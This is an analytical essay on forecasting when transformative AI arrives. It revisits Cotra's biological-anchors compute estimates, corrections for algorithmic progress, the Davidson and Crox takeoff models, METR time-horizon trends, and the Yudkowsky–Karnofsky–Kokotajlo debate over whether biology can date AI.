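The field probably did most of its searching in researchers' heads, but that adds little computation. If it has used a million researcher-years of thought, and each brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s without sleep, the total is about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than the chips performed. But it is clear that thinking achieves far more per operation than blind trials.

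Developers also don't have to pay again for discoveries others have already made. Denain and Wu expected companies that follow the leaders to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, since they can read papers, study rivals' models or train on their output. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for training. Z.ai doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to show whether the expectation holds in general. But copying is clearly cheaper than discovery, so a new developer can use the results of most of the field's past search at almost no cost.

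The search that remains could still delay TAI, and past spending is an imperfect guide to its cost because developers may already have found the easiest ideas. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If all of it went into experiments at the H800 price, it would buy about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A search a millionth the size of evolution's would take 10³⁵ FLOP, or more than four million years at that budget. With a few years of growth, developers could afford a search ten or a hundred times as large as they run now, but if the missing ideas required anything close to evolution's search, they would need a much more efficient way to find them.

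## How far does each premise move the date?

A tenfold error in the compute that TAI needs does not make the wait ten times as long, because the compute available to developers grows by multiplication. Forecasters usually measure it as effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. If algorithms are three times as efficient as in 2020, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁶. The wait is then

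years to wait = log(required ÷ available) ÷ log(yearly growth)

with both amounts in effective FLOP. Growth is the factor by which the available amount rises each year.

AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP is a fair starting figure for 2020. If TAI needs 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, developers need 10⁴ times as much effective compute. Reaching that takes 7.2 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year (4 / log₁₀ 3.6), or 3.9 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

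Both rates come from Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Alexander reports that Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, expected growth of 3.6x a year, while Epoch AI's data show 10.7x. An order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at the slower rate and about one year at the faster.

### Cotra's neural-network hypotheses

In her forecast, Cotra gave only a quarter of the weight to the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors combined, and 65% to three hypotheses in which TAI is an ordinary neural network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. These three differ only in horizon length, which is how much experience the model must go through to get each piece of feedback in training.

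A model that predicts the next word gets feedback at once, so its horizon is about a second. A model that learns to run a company might not get feedback on a decision for months, and the model has to run through those months of experience for each lesson. In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the forecast, Rohin Shah found that Cotra's estimates come to roughly 10³⁰ FLOP for every second of horizon length.

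Her short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, her medium ones from 17 minutes to 12 days, and her long ones from 12 days to 32 years. Their midpoints on a logarithmic scale are 32 seconds, nine hours and one year.

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. If TAI needs abilities that evolution selected for over years of an animal's life, its training episodes might have to last for years too.

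But she saw several ways around this. People can reward behaviour that they expect to be useful later, as parents praise a child for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. Some skills generalise without extra training. For example, a network that learns the rules of addition on small numbers can apply them to large ones. OpenAI Five learned to win 20-minute games of Dota 2 with a horizon of only about two minutes.

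Training will probably mix lessons of many lengths, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest lessons, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. Nobody in 2020 could say which was closer, and the longer horizon delays the date by five years at the faster growth rate or nine at the slower.

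The table applies the formula to all six hypotheses, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP) | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁷ | 7 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 20% | 10³¹ | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 19 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 10³⁸ | 27 | 15 |
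| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 32 | 17 |
| None of these | 10% | Higher still | – | – |

The weights are from Cotra's report. Epoch AI's summary reverses two of them, giving 15% to short horizons and 20% to long ones.

The three hypotheses that require the least compute add up to 35%, so half of the medium-horizon hypothesis's 30% brings the total to 50%. The forecast's median therefore lies near 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, although the distributions overlap too much for this to be exact. Alexander reports that keeping only the medium-horizon hypothesis barely changes the result. The lifetime and evolution anchors nearly cancel each other out, although they get most of the attention in arguments about the forecast.

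### What each premise is worth

The same formula converts disagreements about the premises into years:

| Change in assumption | Orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵ (lifetime anchor) | 2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| The same change (neural-network hypotheses) | 3.6 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Training takes a thousand lifetimes instead of one | 3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
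| The horizon is a year instead of 32 seconds | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Experiments take nine times as much compute as the final run | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| The search takes as much compute as evolution instead of one lifetime | 17 | 31 | 17 |

The brain's speed matters more in the neural-network hypotheses because a bigger network also needs more training data.

Most of these disputes move the date by less than a decade, even at the slower rate. Varying the compute estimate across Carlsmith's mechanistic range, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, moves the lifetime anchor by seven years at most. Needing a search on evolution's scale would move the date far more than anything else in the table, but nothing in AI companies' spending suggests that they need one.

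### How 3 × 10³⁴ became 2052

If growth stayed at 3.6-fold a year, developers would reach 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2041. Cotra's median was 2052 because she did not expect growth to stay that high.

She forecast that spending on the largest run would rise to about $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. Together, these trends would make effective compute grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. At that rate, developers would reach 3 × 10³⁴ around 2043. She also capped spending at 1% of the largest country's GDP and limited how far algorithms could improve, which delays the date further.

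Cotra forecast when somebody could afford the final training run. TAI could come later if data ran short or if making the model reliable took extra years. It could come sooner if developers found a cheaper route, such as a model much better than people at some things and worse at others. Cotra guessed that these effects roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could put it as early as 2040 or as late as 2080. By Epoch AI's account, her model gave an 8% chance of TAI by 2030 and 78% by 2100.

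Cotra's forecast of physical compute has held up very well. She estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Two halvings of the price would raise that to 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2025, so a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶.

### The error in algorithmic progress

Cotra's forecast for algorithms was much less accurate. Alexander puts it at about 30% improvement a year, while the actual figure has been about 200%, or a tripling. Over six years, those rates compound to about a fivefold and a 729-fold gain in efficiency, respectively.

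Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 and measured how much compute each took to match AlexNet. The newest needed 1/44 as much compute as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two or three years, because researchers had been working directly on that test but couldn't do the same for the compute needed to train TAI.

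A halving every 16 months is growth of 68% a year, so Cotra's adjustment explains about a third of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. The rest came from relying on image recognition. Alexander says later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

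More recent estimates agree fairly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three: a halving of required compute every eight months from Epoch AI, a guess of a fourfold improvement a year from Dario Amodei, and a threefold improvement a year from a study of open models. All three depend on the assumption that better algorithms act as a multiplier that is the same at every scale. This simplifies the formula but may be wrong, since some improvements help only large models.

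Alexander claims that correcting this one number would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones, and her own inputs support his claim. If her assumptions about spending and prices are unchanged and algorithms improve threefold a year without a cap, effective compute reaches 10²⁹ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10³⁴ in 2032, so this correction alone moves the date by 20 years.

### Davidson's model and Crox's update

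Alexander also cites a recalculation of Davidson's model that gives a date of 2030, but that result depends on more than faster growth.

Davidson published the model in 2023, in a report for Open Philanthropy. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to all of them, and it assumes that AI speeds up its own development by attracting investment and doing some of the research. Davidson assumed that full automation would take about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, according to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. A lower requirement would bring the date forward and shorten the transition. If the requirement were 10³¹ FLOP, Davidson would give a 70% chance that the transition takes less than three years.

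John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) used Epoch AI's data to raise the model's growth rate for effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year. It also cut the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

| Inputs | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original | About 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

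Crox got the 2030 figure by averaging several scenarios, the most cautious of which gives 2035. Crox attributes about half of the change to faster growth, so Alexander's account overstates the role of algorithmic progress in Davidson's model.

The other half depends on a judgement about AI systems in late 2024. Crox estimated that models such as OpenAI's o1 had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute and could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson had put the gap between 1% and 100% automation at six orders of magnitude of effective compute, which leaves a little over five from 2.5%. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data and considers anything from 1% to 10% possible.

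Crox's method starts from current AI instead of the brain. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* makes the related complaint that estimating the required compute was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. That goes too far, because nobody yet knows how much compute TAI requires, and her median of 3 × 10³⁴ gives a date of 2031 or 2032 once her growth assumptions are corrected. But a forecast of about 2030 is not strong evidence for the biological anchors, since Crox reached it without them.

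In the most aggressive scenario, AI automates all tasks by the end of 2026. That has not happened, as Owen found this year that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development. In the central scenario, AI can do at least 20% of all tasks by now, which is harder to rule out.

### Which year's algorithms?

Cotra's compute requirements are for the algorithms of 2020, but part of her method depended little on the year. To get from the brain's compute to a neural network's, she used Christiano's comparisons of human technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in Alexander's *Open Thread 422*, points out that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar penalty 20 years earlier or later.

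This flaw was minor as long as algorithms seemed to improve slowly. Suppose the penalty described the algorithms of 2000. The requirement would have fallen by 2020, and a forecaster who counted progress only from 2020 would have missed this drop. At Cotra's own rate of 30% a year, algorithms become about 190 times as efficient in 20 years, so by the formula the forecast would be four years too late at 3.6-fold annual growth. If algorithms had tripled in efficiency every year, they would have become 3.5 billion times as efficient, and the forecast would be nine years too late even at 10.7-fold annual growth.

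Cotra also compared AI models directly with animals. She thought AlphaStar, which used about as much computation per second as a bee's brain, was roughly as sophisticated as a bee. That comparison depends on the algorithms of the time, because a better algorithm would have produced a more capable model with the same computation. It is also very subjective, so the base year of her forecast could be off by an unknown number of years.

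### How long can the growth last?

A constant growth rate is the formula's least realistic assumption. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Four more years of that growth would bring it to about $10 trillion a year, roughly a third of current US GDP. The slower rate, a doubling every two years, can't last either. Spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 would pass 1% of US GDP in the early 2040s.

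Electricity may limit training runs before money does. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 200 times as large as GPT-6 Astra's, will probably be possible by 2030. In its forecast, electricity supply limits growth first, followed by chip-making capacity. Crox gives similar limits of around 10²⁹ FLOP for energy, 10³⁰ for chips and data, and 10³¹ for moving data within a data centre.

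If algorithms keep improving threefold a year until 2030, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is more than the medians of the lifetime, short-horizon and genome hypotheses, and about a third of the medium-horizon median. Developers can therefore get close to the middle of Cotra's distribution before they reach the known limits.

Later growth matters mainly for the hypotheses that require more compute. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so that progress which recently took six years would take 20 to 25. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, since finding better algorithms requires experiments that use compute. If both slow by the same proportion, their combined growth falls from 10.7-fold to about twofold a year.

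| Hypothesis | Date if growth stays 10.7-fold | Date if growth falls to twofold in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2028 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2030 | 2031 |
| Medium horizon | 2031 | 2034 |
| Long horizon | 2035 | 2046 |
| Evolution | 2037 | 2056 |

If growth stays steady, the dates in the table span nine years, and the disagreement about evolution hardly matters. The same disagreement moves the date by almost three decades if growth slows. The amount of compute TAI needs therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects growth to slow soon.

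### Does the search get charged twice?

OpenAI spent about nine times as much on experiments and other research compute in 2024 as on its final training runs. The search argument's starting figure of 10²³ FLOP and the growth since then describe final runs alone, and developers already paid for experiments out of the rest of their budgets. A defender of the argument therefore has no reason to add an order of magnitude to every requirement, and one to two years to the date of TAI, to account for this spending. The date moves only if the ratio of research spending to final-run spending changes. If it rose from 9 to 99, a final run would get a tenth of its present share of the budget, which would delay TAI by one to two years.

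Cotra also allowed for the cost of experiments. According to the Alignment Newsletter, she thought a whole project in 2020 cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final run, and expected this to fall to between 2 and 10 times. She supposed that a country might spend 1% of its GDP on AI for five years, and assigned a fifth of that total to the final run. OpenAI's total in 2024 was ten times the cost of its final runs. Assigning a tenth instead of a fifth in her calculation would halve the largest affordable run and delay TAI by about half a year at the slower rate.

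A larger mistake is to count the search for better algorithms twice. The medium-horizon requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it falls to 5 × 10²⁹ by 2030. The 2020 figure is higher because nobody had found the better designs yet, and the forecast already includes ten years for researchers to look for them. Adding the compute for that search to the requirement counts the search once in years and again in FLOP.

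A consistent search argument would include all the compute used to find a design and leave algorithmic progress out of the growth rate. By the figures Alexander uses, physical compute alone has grown 3.6-fold a year, which happens to match the total growth he says Cotra expected. At that rate, a search the size of evolution's would take 32 years from 2020 instead of 17. This avoids the double count, but it assumes that AI developers started with nothing in 2020 and that none of their discoveries reduced the compute needed for the rest of the search.

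A separate adjustment is fair in one case. Cotra distinguished steady improvements from breakthroughs, which turn an impossible training run into a feasible one. The trend in algorithmic progress mostly reflects improvements to neural networks that already worked. If TAI needs something different in kind, such as the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes imagines, the trend is little help in predicting when anyone will find it. The adjustment should then be a probability of a long delay, because nobody can say how many FLOP it would take to find the missing idea.

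A commenter on Byrnes's essay about evolution combined Byrnes's guess of 10 to 100 full training runs with Cotra's other assumptions and used her charts to estimate a 50% chance of TAI by about 2035.

With the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁷ FLOP, those runs would take 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ FLOP in total. By the formula, that much compute becomes available between 2029 and 2031 at 3.6-fold growth, and in 2025 or 2026 at 10.7-fold growth. The commenter's date is later mainly because Cotra expected slower growth after 2025 and gave her distribution a long upper tail. By the faster estimate, developers already have enough compute for all 100 runs, but they don't have the algorithm.

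### What do AI's time horizons show?

Since 2025, forecasters have had a more direct measure of progress than training compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that public models' time horizons have reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and are doubling about every 3.6 months.

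Alexander uses METR's results to judge Cotra's hypotheses. AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds or minutes, yet it isn't transformative, so he rules out the short-horizon hypothesis. He also thinks horizons of years are probably unnecessary, since most projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do.

This reading confuses Cotra's horizon length with METR's time horizon. Cotra's measure is the length of the lessons in training, while METR's is the length of the tasks that the finished model can complete. A model could learn from short lessons and still complete long tasks, as Cotra suggested. Developers also have not yet trained a model with the compute required under the short-horizon hypothesis, which has a median of 10³¹ FLOP in 2020 terms. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 7 × 10²⁹ in 2020 terms. At the faster growth rate, developers would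 reach the median in 2028.

METR's results fit the short-horizon hypothesis better than Alexander allows. Language models get most of their training from predicting the next word, yet they can now do tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day. If every skill required training examples as long as the tasks it is used for, reaching this level should have taken far more compute. The results count most heavily against the long-horizon hypothesis. They don't settle the choice between short and medium horizons, because developers now also train models on tasks that take many steps. At the faster rate, that choice moves the date by a little over three years.

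The trend also gives a forecast that doesn't use the brain. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then by about September 2027 models will complete half of the tasks that take a person a working month, and by late 2028 half of those that take a working year. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, guesses AI will need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months to start seriously improving itself.

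METR's trend is short to extrapolate so far, and most of its tasks have answers that a computer can check. Compute alone also does not explain the recent pace. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compared models available in 2025 and found that ten times as much training compute went with tasks about five times as long. At that ratio, fivefold yearly growth in compute would make tasks about three times as long each year, whereas at METR's current doubling time they become about ten times as long. Some of the difference probably comes from models that reason at length before they answer, an innovation from 2024. Gains of that kind could continue, but they might also run out.

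### The case for several more decades

Ege Erdil, who also estimated evolution's compute from sunlight, argued in 2025 that AI would take about 20 years to automate all the work people can do remotely. He gave about a 30% chance that it would take only 10.

He first considered which trend to extrapolate, and preferred revenue to benchmark scores because the scores don't show how close AI is to doing whole jobs. He estimated that people earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide from work that can be done remotely. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its average rate. But fast-growing industries usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year from 1990 to 2000, and growth then fell to about a tenth of that rate.

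Erdil also doubted that AI could greatly speed up its own development through software alone. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and many improvements work only in large models, so a company with a million AI researchers and no additional chips might soon run out of useful things for them to do. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster over the next decade with little growth in compute. This is a weaker version of the search argument, since it doesn't require anything like evolution's search and assumes only that experiments will continue to need enough compute to limit the pace of progress.

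Erdil estimated the date by applying the brain-compute argument to running AI rather than training it. He expected AI to need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaced. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, all the brains in the world perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s. He calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could pay for ten times that much compute.

The world's AI chips could do about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s in January 2026. If the total keeps tripling each year, it will pass 10²⁵ around the end of 2031, much sooner than Erdil expected. But 10²⁵ FLOP/s would take ten billion H100s, which at one kilowatt each would use about three times as much electricity as the world generates. Chips will become more efficient, but probably not fast enough to keep the total tripling for six years, so Erdil has good reason to expect growth to slow.

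His estimate of how much compute an AI worker needs is easier to dispute. GPT-3, running at human reading speed, used about a thousandth of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. If AI workers needed that little, existing chips could already run more of them than there are people. Erdil answers that AI's advantage shrinks as the work becomes more like a real job. By his estimate, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the research tasks that AI agents did in 2025. Models that work for hours on one problem do use far more compute than a model that reads a page.

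Part of the remaining gap exists because the forecasts are for different events. Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, while Erdil asked when AI would be doing nearly all remote work. Even if developers train such a model around 2031, it could take years to build enough data centres to run it in place of hundreds of millions of workers.

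## Can comparisons with biology date AI at all?

Correcting Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress brings her forecast forward by about 20 years, and nothing in that correction comes from biology. So it's fair to ask what the brain and evolution estimates contribute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that they contribute almost nothing. His argument goes like this:

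1. Brains and computers use computation in very different ways, so the amount that one needs is a poor guide to the amount that the other needs.
2. The amount that AI needs depends on how much its developers know about building it.
3. That knowledge keeps growing, but nobody can graph it or say in advance how much computation each advance will save.
4. So nobody knows how much computation AI will need in a given year, and measuring brains or counting worms can't tell them.

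Yudkowsky thinks people can predict that AGI will arrive eventually. Developers keep getting more hardware and AGI keeps requiring less, so at some point they will have enough. But predicting when requires knowing both trends, and only the growth in available hardware is easy to graph.

He supports the first step by comparing computation with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that this conclusion would be absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how each uses computation, and he thinks the FLOP comparison seems sensible only because of that ignorance.

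One known difference between brains and chips is speed. Even a fast neuron seldom fires more than about 200 times a second, so a brain that recognises a face in half a second can do only about 100 steps in a row. It compensates by using a huge number of neurons at once. A chip can do a billion steps in a row each second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine often can't imitate a fast serial one, so some jobs may take far less computation on a chip. Yudkowsky also thinks the brain is far from the physical limits of efficiency, which Cannell disputes.

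Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it commissioned Cotra's forecast, replied later that month. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if it had reached insect-like ability while using about as much power as an insect, and if no better measure were available. He thinks computation comes much closer to meeting these conditions.

This answers the example well, because AI has improved steadily with training compute over many orders of magnitude. But that evidence comes from AI rather than biology, and it shows only that more computation helps. It doesn't show that AI becomes transformative at the brain's level of computation.

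In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute, Scott Alexander parodies the method with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build spaceships. The scientist reasons that the Moon travels through space, so ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. The longest ship in 1858 is 200 metres long, ship lengths double every 18 years, and he puts the Moon's diameter at 350 kilometres, a tenth of the true figure. Reaching that length takes 10.8 doublings, which gives 2052, the same date as Cotra's median. The parody fails as a criticism of compute trends, since making a ship longer doesn't help it fly. It works better as a criticism of choosing a natural object as the threshold.

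### Can FLOP measure progress when methods change?

Cotra did allow for better methods by assuming they would halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky tested this assumption on the past. At that rate, methods would have become about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using 2006 methods could then have matched the AI of 2021 with 50 times its compute, which Yudkowsky thinks was plainly impossible.

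One of his examples is the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The 2007 winning entry combined 107 models of several kinds. Its makers could not train one bigger model instead, because nobody yet had a standard way to turn much more computation into much better results.

Astral Codex Ten also collects the replies to this objection. Carl Shulman argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, so compute was the best single guide to progress. Researchers also tend to invent methods that suit the machines they have. Mark Xu added that every method keeps improving with more compute only within a certain range. Beyond that range, more compute helps little until someone finds a method with a larger range.

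Computer chess gives some support to both sides. Paul Christiano reported that a modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computation the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so by this measure hardware mattered more. But the old programs basically can't reach the 2015 standard of play on any realistic machine, so better software was essential for reaching that level.

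This affects how to read figures such as 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP "with 2020 algorithms". A developer with that much computation in 2020 might have stopped seeing gains from the available methods long before using it all, so the figure may not describe a training run that would ever have worked. It is still useful for tracking progress if better methods keep arriving on trend.

### From evolution towards a childhood

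Yudkowsky offers one argument of his own for people who insist on comparing AI with biology. He suggests two extremes, the computation evolution used to produce brains and the computation of a single brain. Alexander describes the lower extreme as the computation of a childhood, which is a fairer comparison because it includes learning.

In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer might have known no better way to get AGI than a huge evolutionary contest between programs. Gradient descent made that unnecessary. As people learn more, Yudkowsky expects the computation needed for AGI to keep falling from the amount evolution used towards the amount one brain uses.

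Cotra's figures show how far it had moved by 2020. Her medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP is 6.5 orders of magnitude below her figure for evolution (10⁴¹) and 10.5 above her figure for a human lifetime (10²⁴). Yudkowsky, who remembered the evolution figure as about 10⁴³, put the movement at ten orders of magnitude.

He thought this implied shorter timelines than Cotra's, because a forecaster who picks the cheapest known method and waits until somebody can afford it underestimates the chance that a cheaper one will appear first. If neural networks were good enough, AGI might come soon. If they would lead to AGI only around 2050, researchers had 30 years to find something better, and strong reasons to look. Either way, AGI would probably arrive before 2050.

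New methods don't always need less computation, though. Deep learning takes far more training than the chess programs Moravec knew. Yudkowsky answers that deep learning let developers substitute computation for knowledge, and that they have already made much of the substitution that is possible. He expects later methods to use more knowledge and less brute force. That is plausible, but it's a hunch about research nobody has done yet.

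In the essay's dialogue, an imagined Open Philanthropy also asks him how he can know that Cotra's estimate is too late if it is uninformative. He concedes that the objection has some justice and separates two claims, that biological estimates provide very little information about dates and that his own picture of AI research makes 2050 look too late.

His two extremes suggest which way the compute requirement will move, but not how fast. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the requirement would fall from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to a lifetime's 10²⁴ in 22 years, even with no growth in hardware. But the threefold rate comes from measuring AI systems, and the comparison with biology gives no date without it.

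Yudkowsky argues that even a forecaster who is unsure of all this shouldn't lean towards the biological median, because spreading a forecast over a longer period is not always more modest. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away implies about 99% confidence that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, even though it looks extremely uncertain.

### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky thinks Yudkowsky spends most of his essay attacking a claim Cotra did not make. Cotra's model estimates when developers could afford one very expensive route to TAI. If a cheaper route exists, somebody will probably take it sooner, so the model's date is a soft upper bound on when TAI will arrive. On this reading, a new method that saves computation doesn't refute the forecast. Karnofsky also could not see why the total computation used by evolution should be irrelevant, since people can presumably use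 computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

That is a reasonable way to use Cotra's model, but she treated her median as a central estimate, with possible delays roughly cancelling out the chance of a route that needs less compute. Yudkowsky's objection to the median is therefore a fair response to her published forecast, even if it doesn't apply to Karnofsky's version.

An upper bound also requires that the compute-heavy route would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he guessed that a GPT-style network scaled up to brain size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level people then expected of GPT-4. Models have since far surpassed that level with much less computation than he was discussing. Developers also changed their training methods, so nobody has tested his exact claim, but there is now much less reason for the doubt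 behind it.

The lower bound is less secure than the upper one. Nobody has a program that learns as a child does, so the figure of 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't show that developers could ever train TAI with so little compute. It also doesn't show that they would need that much. Yudkowsky, for example, imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995. Companies have trained models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP without getting TAI, which is better evidence for a lower bound, but that bound comes from AI training rather than biology and rises as training runs grow.

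The upper bound of 10⁴¹ FLOP leaves out some of the computation needed to replay evolution, but this matters little, because developers don't have to replay it exactly. A harder objection to answer, from one critic of Karnofsky's reply, is that a bound so far out of reach is uninformative. The 10⁴³ operations in Yudkowsky's essay would take a hypothetical computer powered by the Sun's entire output more than three months.

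A defender answered that even a distant upper bound on the compute required raises the probability of each smaller amount. If the requirement is equally likely to fall anywhere in the next 20 orders of magnitude, each order gets a 5% chance, compared with 2.5% if the range is 40. The critic replied that the compute needed for brute-force evolution is weak evidence about neural networks, because reductions of 20 orders of magnitude come from switching to a different kind of algorithm, not from improving the old one.

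The defender's method starts from GPT-6 Astra's training run, which was worth about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, some 11 orders of magnitude below 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough. Spreading that 90% evenly over the gap gives each order of magnitude about 8%. The cumulative probability then passes 50% in about six years if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, or in about 21 years if it only doubles each year.

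The bounds can produce a forecast only if we add a growth rate from outside biology and assume we know almost nothing about where between them the answer lies. Anyone who thinks current models are already close to TAI, or that they lack something essential, has good reason not to spread the probability evenly between the bounds.

### Birds, brains and aeroplanes

The brain is intricate, efficient and poorly understood, which leads many people to resist short timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on the AI Futures team, thinks this is almost no evidence that TAI will be hard to build. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient things even when a simple, wasteful design would work. If TAI needed only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, brains would still look just as they do.

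The reasoning fits in one line:

new odds that TAI is hard = old odds × P(intricate brain if TAI is hard) ÷ P(intricate brain if TAI is easy)

If evolution would have made an intricate brain in either case, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the odds hardly change.

Kokotajlo uses flight as an example. A bird's wing flaps, twists and folds, and it grows and heals on its own. Someone in 1900 who judged the difficulty of flight by this complexity would have expected a long wait. The first aeroplanes had wings that didn't flap and a separate engine, and they couldn't perch, find their own fuel or heal, but they flew soon after engines became light and powerful enough. Kokotajlo takes this as weak evidence for the lifetime anchor, because once machines match nature in the most important quantity, the remaining problems may be fairly easy.

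This version of the brain-compute argument is better than one that only compares two numbers, because it gives a reason to expect software to follow hardware. It also weakens a version of the search argument, because even if evolution found many clever tricks on the way to human intelligence, we can't assume that a machine needs them all.

The comparison could fail, however. Flight is only one case, and people remember it because it went well. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay asked whether other machines that imitate living things show the same pattern, which is the right test. Yudkowsky gives a counterexample, arguing that if matching a brain's computation were nearly enough, the supercomputers of Moravec's day should have been better at matching the agility and vision of spiders.

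Aircraft designers also knew what to measure. In 1901, the Wright brothers searched over wing designs very cheaply by testing about 200 small models in a home-made wind tunnel, and they used the results to shape a full-size wing. Language-model developers can do something similar, because they can predict a good deal about large training runs from small ones. But if TAI needs an ability that appears only after long training at full size, developers can't use small runs to test designs for it.

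Finally, computation may not matter to intelligence in the way engine power matters to flight. Engineers could calculate roughly how much power an aeroplane of a given weight needed. Nobody can make a similar estimate of the computation TAI needs, which was Yudkowsky's original complaint. Kokotajlo's argument removes a reason to think TAI is far off, but gives much less reason to think it is near.

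### Did Cotra's model help or mislead?

Yudkowsky reopened the argument on 20 December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He asked readers to refute his belief that Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement had promoted bad AI timelines and let them control funding. In the discussion, he called his 2021 criticism of Cotra clearly correct in retrospect. He thought that sponsoring and citing her work reflected badly on Open Philanthropy, and that admitting ignorance would have been better than giving a lot of wrong numbers.

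Kokotajlo disagreed about the model's value. At the time, he had set each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and got a median of about 2030. He regards his own work on short timelines as building on hers. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could just as easily give 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, but agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

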